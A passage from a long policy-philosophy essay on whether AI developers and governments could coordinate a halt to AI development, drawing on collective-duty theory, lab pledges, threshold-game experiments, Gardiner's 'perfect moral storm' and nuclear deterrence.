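Collins thinks that only something that can make decisions can have a duty. Blomberg and Petersson reply that Agnetha and Benny can have a duty together if each can work out what the two of them should do, even if the pair doesn't make decisions as a single agent.

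The pair can have this duty even when neither has a duty to act alone. Suppose each knows that the other is too weak-willed to go into the fire. Going in alone would be pointless, so neither has to, but together they still ought to save the children. Likewise, Slice and Patch, the surgeon and his assistant who both went golfing, failed as a pair in a duty to operate, even if neither man failed in a duty of his own. The group's reasoning is supposed to settle what its members choose, so it can't treat a member's unwillingness as a fixed fact.

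Blomberg and Petersson suggest that it may be fair to blame people for not identifying with a group, even if they can't directly choose to do so. They compare this to forgetting a promise, which people are blamed for even though they can't directly choose to remember it at the right moment. People can influence their memory indirectly, for instance by writing a reminder in a calendar, and they may have similar influence over whether they take the group's perspective.

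This account supports a duty for A and B in year 1 much better than a duty for humanity. Blomberg and Petersson say that people picked at random from around the world don't have a joint duty merely because each sometimes thinks as a member of a group. Their situation has to make it likely that they will think this way, as it does when they share a space or can talk. Blomberg and Petersson are somewhat sceptical about extending lessons from two rescuers to problems like global warming, where people may not know who the others are or what to do. But they suggest that addressing a demand to a group can help its members take the group's perspective. So a warning addressed to "humanity" could be useful even if the people who hear it don't yet have a joint duty.

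The account has an awkward consequence for governments. In a variation on the fire, Agnetha can either save one child by herself or help Benny save three others. If morality lets her give extra weight to saving a child herself, then from her own perspective she may choose the certain rescue, but from the group's perspective she ought to help save the three. Blomberg and Petersson think that no neutral standpoint settles which perspective she should take. Similarly, a government with special duties to its own citizens might be permitted to race from its own perspective but required to stop from the one it shares with its rival. Schwenkenbecher disagrees because she thinks the value of the joint option is a reason to think as a group. If she is wrong, there may be no argument that could show a government it is mistaken to ignore the shared perspective.

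### Katja Grace's five people

The researcher Katja Grace doubts that a halt needs anything like eight billion people. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that four of the people racing to build dangerous AI also call it a huge and imminent risk: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. She suggests that if these four agreed to pause together, the pause would happen. She accepts that they would also need China's leader, but asks what stops them from talking to him, since they are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was on a team that won a world championship in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

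Five people who can phone each other are much more like Agnetha and Benny than like humanity. If each independently team-reasoned with probability 0.8, the chance that all five did would be about 0.33, and conversation could raise it. But Grace argues mostly by asking questions, and some of the answers are discouraging.

The five may not all want a pause. In November Amodei called it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, Grace is right to call this a coordination problem. Otherwise, better communication with his rivals will not produce a pause.

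Competition law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that rivals who agree to slow down could face trouble under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because a court might see a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions protect them only in part. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei has asked for a waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits. Congress could provide one, but without it the four executives can't safely settle the matter in private.

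They would also need governments to deal with other developers, and Grace's list leaves out the American president. In September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump then rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The executives easily agreed on a general aim, as Grace would expect, but the two governments were much harder to persuade.

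### What a public letter makes known

Public statements can help even when they bind nobody, because they create common knowledge. In a coordination problem, that may be all that two willing developers need to stop. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that a reason for signing the July employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was that it helped to establish common knowledge about the possible need for ways to coordinate. The other signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so none of these companies can now assume that its rivals' leading researchers see no problem.

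This helps much less in a cooperation problem like the two-bloc game, where a bloc does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will stop. The letter also publicises a reason for pessimism, since its signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, adds that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. That may be true, and it is a good reason to ask governments for help, but a developer that believes it will also assign a low value to *w* and be less inclined to go first.

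### What Amodei and Altman pledged

Some of the September statements were only hopes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (reported in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He went on to say that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026), but he did not promise that OpenAI would slow down.

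A few days later, Amodei proposed a three-step plan that combined a promise with two requests, as Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out. He promised outside evaluators desks, laptops and the right to publish bad news. Il Foglio considers the promise credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality and freedom to manage its own affairs. Altman then said that OpenAI would adopt the same approach. Musk also agreed with Amodei but, according to Outlook India, added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

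| Statement in September 2026 | Did it depend on others? | What it committed the speaker's company to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei on embedded evaluators | No | Giving outsiders access like that of employees |
| Altman on embedded evaluators | No | The same access at OpenAI |
| Amodei on common standards and limits | Yes, on other companies and probably on governments | Nothing until they agree |
| Amodei on coordination with authoritarian states | Yes, on governments | Nothing |
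| Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements | No | Nothing |

The two binding commitments were therefore unconditional, and neither was to slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He and Altman also made separate promises rather than a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, since Amodei could withdraw his without Altman's consent. On Bratman's account, the executives hardly shared an intention to slow down either. Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of AI models, whereas Musk expected research to continue in private, so their plans didn't mesh.

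Anthropic has since acted on its promise by agreeing in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have done well to let evaluators in, but haven't given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Karpf (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Evaluators without government backing can't make a company stop. They could still tell its rivals whether it had stopped, which is the assurance that Sugden's cautious team reasoners need.

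AI companies have made other conditional promises. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. But OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was ahead and careful enough. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which dismisses it as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep. That may be too harsh, because such a promise shows others that their own restraint could be worthwhile. But a single holdout releases everyone else from the promise, and each additional rival makes a holdout more likely.

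In November Amodei took a small step without waiting for anyone. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Häggström calculates that if AI gets out of control after six more generations of models, the 14-day waits will have delayed it by a total of 84 days. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

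The two-bloc game seems to support Amodei, since a bloc that stops alone gets −6 and lowers the average from 4 to 3. But Häggström would reject its payoffs. If a race is likely to kill everyone, the payoff of 4 for racing together is far too high, and a company that delayed the disaster by stopping alone might lose nothing it would have kept by racing.

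## What experiments show about groups facing a shared threshold

Amodei and Häggström disagree partly because nobody knows what a company would gain or lose by stopping alone. Researchers set the payoffs in a laboratory game, so they can see whether people reach a shared target when everyone would gain from reaching it. They designed most of these games with climate change in mind, but the games are relevant to any danger that becomes disastrous past some threshold.

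### How likely the loss is

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced one of the best-known games in 2008. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six players receive €40 each and have ten rounds to contribute €120 between them. Each player gives €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reaches the target, the players keep what they haven't given. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

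Most groups missed the target, and even at a 90 per cent risk only about half reached it. Some of these failures made financial sense. An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves a player with €20 if the group succeeds. The table compares this with what players can expect if nobody gives anything:

| Risk of losing the money | Each player gives €20 | Nobody gives anything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
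| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

At a 10 per cent risk, the players do better by ignoring the target. At 90 per cent, ignoring it leaves them much worse off, but each player can still hope to give less than €20 and have the others make up the difference.

These percentages don't apply to AI, because a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be a much stronger reason to act than a 10 per cent chance of losing €40. Still, the game suggests that governments will give up little for a halt if they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

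Even a serious accident may not persuade a group to act. In a newer climate game by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, also with six players and ten rounds, repeated damage did not reliably make groups act, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*. Talking may help more, since *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although this had no effect on committed free riders.

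### A threshold that nobody can locate

The players in Milinski's game know exactly how much they have to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know the amount in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and give them to the group. Each chip given paid every member €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then contributed once.

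An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the others give their shares, a student who gives one €1 chip too few saves €1 but loses more than €15. Students who trust each other to give therefore do better by giving too, as in a coordination problem.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all equally likely, so the group needed 200 to be safe. Each €1 chip lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. With the €0.05 payment, that student gets €0.20 for €1. Uncertainty therefore turns the coordination problem into a cooperation problem, because a chip is worth €2 to the ten students together but each student does better by keeping the money.

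The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, including all ten that didn't know whether the loss would be €10, €20 or something in between. None of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold avoided the loss. They gave fewer than 80 chips on average, too few to reach even the lowest possible threshold. Students were also less likely to keep their pledges when they didn't know the threshold. More than three quarters gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged.

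Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse. If the possible thresholds cover a range of *R* chips, each chip within the range lowers the risk by 1/*R*. Buying a €1 chip is worthwhile for the buyer only if

15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that *R* can be at most about 15.8. They tested ranges on both sides of this dividing line, with ten groups of ten students for each:

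| Possible threshold | Prediction | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Success | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Success | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they may come from the same groups, which leaves only the three middle rows as clearly new evidence.

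### What this means for AI's point of no return

Nobody knows how capable AI can become before people lose control of it, or how long they have left to arrange a halt. Suppose, for illustration, that the last chance to arrange one is equally likely to fall in any of the next sixty months. One more month of development then adds only a sixtieth to the risk of being too late. A government may decide that a month's progress is worth that risk, and reason the same way the following month. If it knew which month was the last, it would have to weigh that month's progress against the whole catastrophe.

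But the size of the catastrophe also matters. The widest range of possible thresholds that players can tolerate is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, that limit would rise to about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would leave a coordination problem. So uncertainty about the threshold gives people little reason to race if they are convinced that crossing it would kill everyone. It matters more to a government that thinks the catastrophe would be survivable, or that expects to gain a great deal from each further step. Barrett and Dannenberg never tested losses above €20, so their experiments can't show whether people facing a far greater loss would cooperate despite the uncertainty.

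*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual harm. Campaigners therefore have some reason to speak of a point of no return even if they can't say when it will come.

Scientists could also try to narrow the range by looking for warning signs. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that such signs may never appear, may leave too much uncertainty, or may come too late to do much about the danger. A warning about AI would come too late if it left governments less time than they need to bring about a halt.

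These experiments suggest changing the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country had reason to join if it expected others to join. Denying AI chips to non-members, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, could work the same way even if no one knows where the threshold is.

### Benefits that arrive late

In these games, players are paid soon after they finish. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) delayed the reward in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Each player in a group of six again had €40, and the group again had a target of €120. Reaching it earned a further €45 per player. Some groups would get this money a day later and others after seven weeks. For the remaining groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would help the climate decades later but bring the players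 nothing.

None of the 11 groups in the oak version reached the target. One came close, with €116 (Jacquet 2013, *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*). The seven-week delay had a weaker effect. The oak version changes who benefits as well as when, so it can't show that delay alone made those groups fail. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021, *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*) found that people left more of a shared resource for the next group if they had a 50 per cent chance of being in that group.

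Whether a halt resembles the oak-tree version depends on when people expect the catastrophe. Those who expect it within ten years would be protecting themselves, which is closer to the seven-week version. For those who expect it in a century, the benefits go to strangers. That needn't make the effort hopeless. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* that people discount benefits to future generations less when the appeal is to their wish to leave a legacy.

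### What a binding vote can do

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied groups that gain nothing by holding back. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80 per cent chance that another follows.

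When players chose individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of ten units. But of the 18 pools that went on to a second group, only four had been refilled, and no fourth group received a full pool. Hauser and colleagues then had the players vote. Each of the five players in a group proposed an amount, and everybody received the median. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

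Voting helps so much because a fair majority is then enough to protect the pool. Suppose that fair players take ten units, greedy ones take 20, and each of the five players is fair with probability 0.68. Without a vote, one greedy player is enough to ruin the pool, so all five must be fair, and the chance of this is about 15 per cent. With a vote, only three must be fair, and the chance rises to 81 per cent even though each player is no more likely to be fair. In fact, 88 per cent of players proposed a fair amount when they voted, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. That raises the chance to almost 99 per cent.

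The vote has to bind everyone, and it worked much less well when it bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 per cent under the full one. A treaty between A, B and C in year 4 of the four-bloc example would be like the partial vote, because D and the outside builders could carry on.

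In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) tested whether voting helps when the threshold is uncertain. They recruited 415 people online and set the threshold at 40 units, but told some players only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting sustained the pools whether or not players knew the exact threshold. Without voting, groups did about equally badly in both cases.

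This seems to conflict with Barrett and Dannenberg's results, but the incentives differ. Barrett and Dannenberg's students would lose €15 if the group failed, so knowing the threshold gave even a selfish student a reason to contribute. Balmford and colleagues' players never gained by saving the pool, so they had no selfish reason to save it that uncertainty could remove.

The experiments support the idea that the same people can achieve more with a decision procedure than without one. But the researchers imposed the vote and carried out its result, so players didn't have to agree to be bound and couldn't refuse afterwards. Governments would have to set up the vote and carry out its result themselves. The vote also worked because most players were already willing to hold back. If most of the powers wanted to race, a median vote could commit them all to racing.

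Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, found that players in a similar game could partly sustain cooperation without a central authority by punishing each other. Governments can do something similar through sanctions, though punishing a nuclear power is riskier than fining a fellow player.

### From players to rival powers

The players in these experiments have very little at stake. In Balmford and colleagues' study, they could win at most a dollar on top of their fee. The researchers cite work suggesting that the size of the stakes has limited influence on behaviour, but no laboratory can offer a prize comparable to military dominance.

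The players are also individuals, many of them students, whereas a halt depends on governments and companies. Balmford and colleagues cite earlier work in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided for a group. Most of these games also lack the kind of inequality that exists among AI powers. *Resource heterogeneity* reran Milinski's game at a 90 per cent risk and compared it with a version in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Inequality led to an unfair division of the effort, which suggests that countries may also quarrel over who should give up most.

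Players who hold back contributions in a threshold game save money but don't gain power over the others. An AI race adds the temptation of gaining that power, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies it through a game. The experiment paired 338 people online as rival companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each. The winner got 100 points, worth £2, but risked losing everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

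Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. This was reasonable, because over an average race of nine rounds, two players who are always unsafe can expect about 61 points each, compared with 59 if both are always safe. But players still chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both higher risk levels, even though two players who are always unsafe can expect only about 7 points each when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

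Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk to matter. Neither was true. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to play unsafely after their rival had, and in some circumstances when they were behind. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the result depends on which variables the analysis includes. In the analysis they planned in advance, both effects narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

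Their game also differs from an AI catastrophe in who gets hurt. A setback wipes out only the winner's earnings, so a careful player who loses the race is safe. If an AI catastrophe would hit everyone, a careful developer could be ruined by its rival's recklessness, and might see even less reason to be careful alone.

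## The perfect moral storm, from climate change to AI

Players who took risks in the experimental AI race could lose their own winnings, whereas much of the harm from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) that this makes the problem much harder than an ordinary failure to cooperate. His title alludes to the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat that met three storms at once. He calls the three storms of climate change global, intergenerational and theoretical, and thinks that together they tempt people to deceive themselves about what they are doing. Even people who knew what a fair climate policy was might therefore find it hard to carry out.

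### Three storms

The *global storm* has three sources. Emissions from anywhere affect the climate everywhere, a vast number of people and institutions produce them, and no world body can make the emitters stop. Countries therefore face a cooperation problem that looks like a *prisoner's dilemma*, since each does better by leaving the cuts to others.

Gardiner doesn't think this is hopeless by itself. Countries also deal with each other on trade and security, so they could agree to punish free riders. But nobody knows exactly how much each country would suffer, so some may wonder whether a warmer world would suit them. Whole economies depend on fossil fuels, so powerful people will resist change. And the poor countries that are most at risk can't hold the rich ones to account.

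The *intergenerational storm* has the same three sources, spread over time. According to one estimate Gardiner cites, 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years. By 2000, past emissions had committed the world to at least another half a degree of warming, so by the time people notice serious damage, more is on its way. A government that cuts emissions pays for it now, while most of the benefit goes to people who can't vote yet. Generations that never coexist can't unite and act as a single agent, as two countries in principle could.

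The *theoretical storm* is the weakness of existing moral theories. Gardiner says even the best of them are poor at handling scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, the value of nature, and people whose existence depends on our choices.

### Why later generations cannot strike a deal

An invented example shows how the intergenerational problem differs from a prisoner's dilemma. The generations never overlap, and each can pollute or hold back. Polluting benefits the generation that does it by 3 units and harms the next generation by 5.

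| | First generation | Each later generation |
|---|---|---|
| All hold back | 0 | 0 |
| All pollute | 3 | −2 |

Each generation gains 3 by polluting, whatever the earlier ones did. Yet every generation except the first would prefer that all held back, because it would then get 0 instead of −2. If two neighbouring countries harmed each other on these terms, they could sign a treaty and both go from −2 to 0. But the first generation gets 3 by polluting, and the second has nothing to offer it and no way to punish it. Once the first has polluted, the second gets −5 if it holds back and −2 if it pollutes too.

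Gardiner calls this the Pure Intergenerational Problem. He considers it worse than a prisoner's dilemma because one party doesn't want the cooperative outcome, and because parties who never meet can't set up sanctions or return favours. He grants that real generations overlap and that this complicates the picture, but he doesn't think it removes the basic problem. People are also less selfish than the example assumes. In the experiments by Hauser and colleagues, most players left enough for the next group even though they gained nothing by it.

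Passing the problem on also makes it bigger, because people go on building power stations and factories that burn fossil fuels. Gardiner adds that an early generation might let the climate cross a threshold that puts a later one in great danger. The later generation might then have to emit still more to save itself, harming people who live after it. It could plead self-defence, but the early generation would have acted badly by putting it in that position.

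### Moral corruption

Gardiner thinks the storms make people vulnerable to *moral corruption*, a distortion in how they think and talk about the problem. He lists eight forms: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. He says most about selective attention. Politicians who want to delay can dwell on scientific uncertainty and the cost of acting, and say little about how delay will affect later generations.

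He suspects that theorists do this too. The usual model of climate change as a prisoner's dilemma between countries treats each government as if it represented all its citizens, present and future, which hides the conflict between generations. Governments can then negotiate a weak agreement and celebrate it as a triumph. In 2026 Gardiner brought this charge against the 2015 Paris climate agreement. *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"* (Hourdequin, 2026) explains his complaint that the agreement aims to keep warming below 2°C but does nothing to ensure that countries' pledges are enough to meet that goal.

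Accusations of selective attention are easy to make but hard to test. An essay from the Carnegie Council accuses people who expect AI's benefits to outweigh its harms of playing down the harms. It also criticizes "excessive fixation" on AI's technological risks. The first complaint could apply to AI companies and the second to people campaigning for a halt to AI development.

Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, describes a more precise idea, *creative myopia*. A person gives strong moral reasons for doing something, but those reasons support it only because the person has already ruled out better options from less worthy motives. Suppose an AI company says that it must build superintelligence so that a careful developer gets there first. If a halt were possible, the same concern for safety would be an even stronger reason to halt. A company that dismisses a halt because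 it would lose money is guilty of creative myopia, but the charge does not apply to a company that has honestly looked for a way to bring about a halt and found none.

### Nuclear deterrence as a case in between

Nuclear weapons resemble both climate change and AI. A few governments control them, and a war could kill the people who chose to keep them. But *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) argues that each generation also leaves the risk to later ones. States with nuclear weapons gain status immediately and, many believe, a lower risk of conventional war, while a nuclear war may come long after today's leaders and voters are dead.

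Rendall thinks the yearly risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. If it were exactly one in a hundred and never changed, the chance of nuclear war would grow as follows:

| Period | Chance of at least one nuclear war |
|---|---|
| A four-year term of office | 4% |
| 40 years | 33% |
| 100 years | 63% |
| 500 years | 99% |

A president can expect to leave office before a nuclear war, and most adults can expect to die before one, but some generation will almost certainly live to see it. Keeping nuclear weapons may therefore be a good bet for each generation until the war comes. *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (Rendall, 2007) concludes that perpetuating deterrence is foolish if it doesn't work and exploitative if it does, because it gives present people "a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves the survivors of a later war to deal with the aftermath.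 *Nuclear Deterrence* (Rendall, 2021) adds that most of the damage would fall on third parties, including neutral countries and animals, and that future generations would be the largest group of victims.

The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, is more accepting of deterrence. He thinks some risk is unavoidable and the moral task is to find the best way to lower it. Cutting the yearly risk from one in a hundred to one in a thousand lowers the chance of war within a century from 63 to about 10 per cent. Rendall also wants to lower the risk to gain time, in the hope that political or technological change will eventually make the weapons harmless.

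A survey from the 1980s that Rendall describes suggests that people can fail to act even when they think that they themselves will die. Among students questioned by two researchers at the University of New Hampshire, 44 per cent put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50 per cent or more, and 88 per cent did not expect or want to survive one. More than half were active in other political causes, but only 12 per cent did anything directly related to the arms race. Other research that Rendall cites suggests that people did little because they thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, doubted that disarmament was feasible, and blamed other countries.

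### How AI compares

| | Climate change | Nuclear deterrence | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to act | Nearly everyone | A few governments | A few companies and governments now, perhaps many more later |
| When the worst harm would come | Over decades to millennia | At any time, but perhaps not for generations | Unknown, perhaps within years |
| Who would suffer | Mainly later generations and poor countries | The countries at war, neutral countries and later generations | Perhaps everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later |
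| What a lone holdout could gain | Cheap energy | Military power over states that had disarmed | Perhaps lasting dominance |

Gardiner's description of weak institutions applies to AI, since no authority can order every developer to stop. His point about other dealings between countries applies too, because states can use trade to pressure each other, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

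AI's victims might be even less able to object than those of climate change. People who live through a hotter century can at least blame their ancestors, but if AI causes human extinction, later generations will never exist to blame anyone. Some philosophers would call the loss of those future lives the worst part of the catastrophe, while others would say that nobody can wrong a person who never exists. This dispute is the theoretical storm at its most severe, but people don't need to settle it to see that killing everyone now alive would be terrible.

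Delay could also force later governments into the kind of tragic choice Gardiner describes. A later government might be able to prevent a catastrophe only by monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong.

AI is easier to deal with than climate change because it has few developers. The head of a leading AI company has a real influence on AI, while one driver's car makes almost no difference to the climate. Katja Grace points out that five people might be able to arrange a pause in AI, which so few people couldn't do for carbon emissions. When so few people are involved, a single leader can matter. Rendall credits Mikhail Gorbachev, who made overtures to the West partly because he feared nuclear war, with opening a window for radical change. But this advantage may not last. In the four-bloc example, the problem starts out like nuclear weapons and becomes more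 like climate change as the number of builders grows.

AI also differs in that the harm may fall on the people now deciding. This weakens the intergenerational problem without removing it. Suppose that superintelligence would add a tenth to the value of the rest of present people's lives if it went well. A long halt would deny them this gain but make AI safe for later generations. People who cared only about themselves should accept a risk of extinction of up to about 9 per cent. If they also counted later generations, whose lives might be worth 99 times as much in total, they should accept no more than about 0.1 per cent. If the risk is between those two limits, the present generation gains from going ahead at its descendants' expense. Above 9 per cent, even selfish people have reason to want a halt, although the New Hampshire students show that they may still do little about it.

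The gains from being first make AI harder to deal with than climate change. A country that keeps burning coal saves money but gains little power over countries that have stopped. If only one country built superintelligence and could control it, that country might be able to dominate the rest. A government might therefore join the race out of fear, even if it would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. Other countries can impose tariffs on a persistent polluter for decades, but they may be unable to punish the winner of an AI race, so inspections and sanctions would have to work before anybody wins.

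In *The perfect technological storm*, Kaas (2024) uses the same image for a different danger. His three converging problems are that people can't see how AI systems reach their results, that they trust machines too much, and that it is hard to say who is responsible for what the machines do. He argues that together these can lull people into *moral complacency*, in which they leave decisions to AI and stop taking responsibility for them. He writes about how people keep control over the AI they use, not whether they could halt its development. The two might be connected, though, because officials who rely on AI for advice could find it harder to judge for themselves when to halt it.

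### One game or several

The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler criticise Gardiner's use of game theory. They think he treats climate change as "one big game" and asks which game it is, when he should use different games for different parts of the problem. They particularly recommend the stag hunt, the game in the earlier example of two hunters who settle for hares. In their view, the prisoner's dilemma is about keeping cooperation going, and the stag hunt is about getting it started.

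Gardiner replies that his account already contains several problems, some of which call for different games. But the same part of a problem can't be both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so one still has to choose between them. He also doubts that today's weak climate policies are the hares. If governments care mainly about their present citizens, a weak agreement that costs those citizens little may be the stag. If they cared properly about later generations, they might be alarmed enough to insist on strong climate action and no longer see the present situation as a tolerable second best.

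This reflects a disagreement about what would help. Smead and Sandler cite a survey by Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad, who think the main barrier to a climate agreement may be that leading governments don't grasp how serious the risk is. Gardiner thinks this misses the conflict between generations. A government that fully understands the science may still do little if it expects other people to suffer the consequences.

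Smead and Sandler's approach seems more useful for AI than Gardiner allows for climate change, because governments' beliefs about AI vary so much. Two governments that both expect superintelligence to kill their own citizens within ten years could well be in a stag hunt, the coordination problem described in the first section, and each needs assurance that the other will cooperate. If each expects to win the race and stay in control, they face a prisoner's dilemma and need penalties. If they think the danger is a century away, they have Gardiner's problem, and neither assurance nor penalties will make them care about the danger. So DeCanio and Fremstad's diagnosis is more plausible for AI than for climate change, since evidence that the danger is near could change which problem governments face. But Gardiner is right that a negotiator has to find out which problem it is.

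### Explaining failure or excusing it

Some readers take Gardiner's account as a reason to give up. A reviewer of his 2011 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews feared that many readers would conclude that no effective solution exists. Hourdequin worries that the diagnosis could become self-fulfilling. Some of her students accept it and decide that only self-interest can ever motivate climate policy. On that view, poor countries might have to pay rich countries to cut emissions.

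Hourdequin also describes a habit of thought she calls "there is no alternative". People who care about climate change but also value their present way of life reconcile the two by telling themselves that change is impossible. *The Birth of Nuclear Eternity* makes the related argument that treating nuclear weapons as "here to stay" took them out of democratic choice. Repeating that nobody can stop the AI race may take AI out of democratic choice too, which is the danger Southwood saw in mistaken claims of infeasibility.

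Such arguments can also be inconsistent. Gardiner notes that some people recommend geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, because governments are too slow to cut emissions. They forget that governments this slow are also unlikely to carry it out responsibly. Similarly, someone who says governments are too short-sighted to agree on a halt can't simply assume they will regulate an AI race well.

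Gardiner doesn't offer the storm as an excuse. He thinks that citizens delegate some of their responsibilities to governments and get them back if those governments fail. For example, if the whole police force of upstate New York resigned and every level of government failed to restore order in Albany, other citizens would not be "off the hook". They would not normally have to pick up rifles and go there, but they ought to press existing institutions to do their job, help create new ones if that proved hopeless, and refrain from profiting from the disorder. For climate change, he proposes a global constitutional convention to represent future generations. This could take far longer than the four-bloc example allows, so people who want an AI halt would probably have to start with existing governments.

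Whether the storm excuses someone depends on what that person could have done. An engineer with no influence over her company or government can say she was unable to stop the AI race. The leaders of the powers in the race can't say the same, because their own choices are part of it. The first generation in the table pollutes because it gains 3 by doing so, but it could have held back, which would have left the second generation better off by 5.

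## Five definitions of humanity's point of no return

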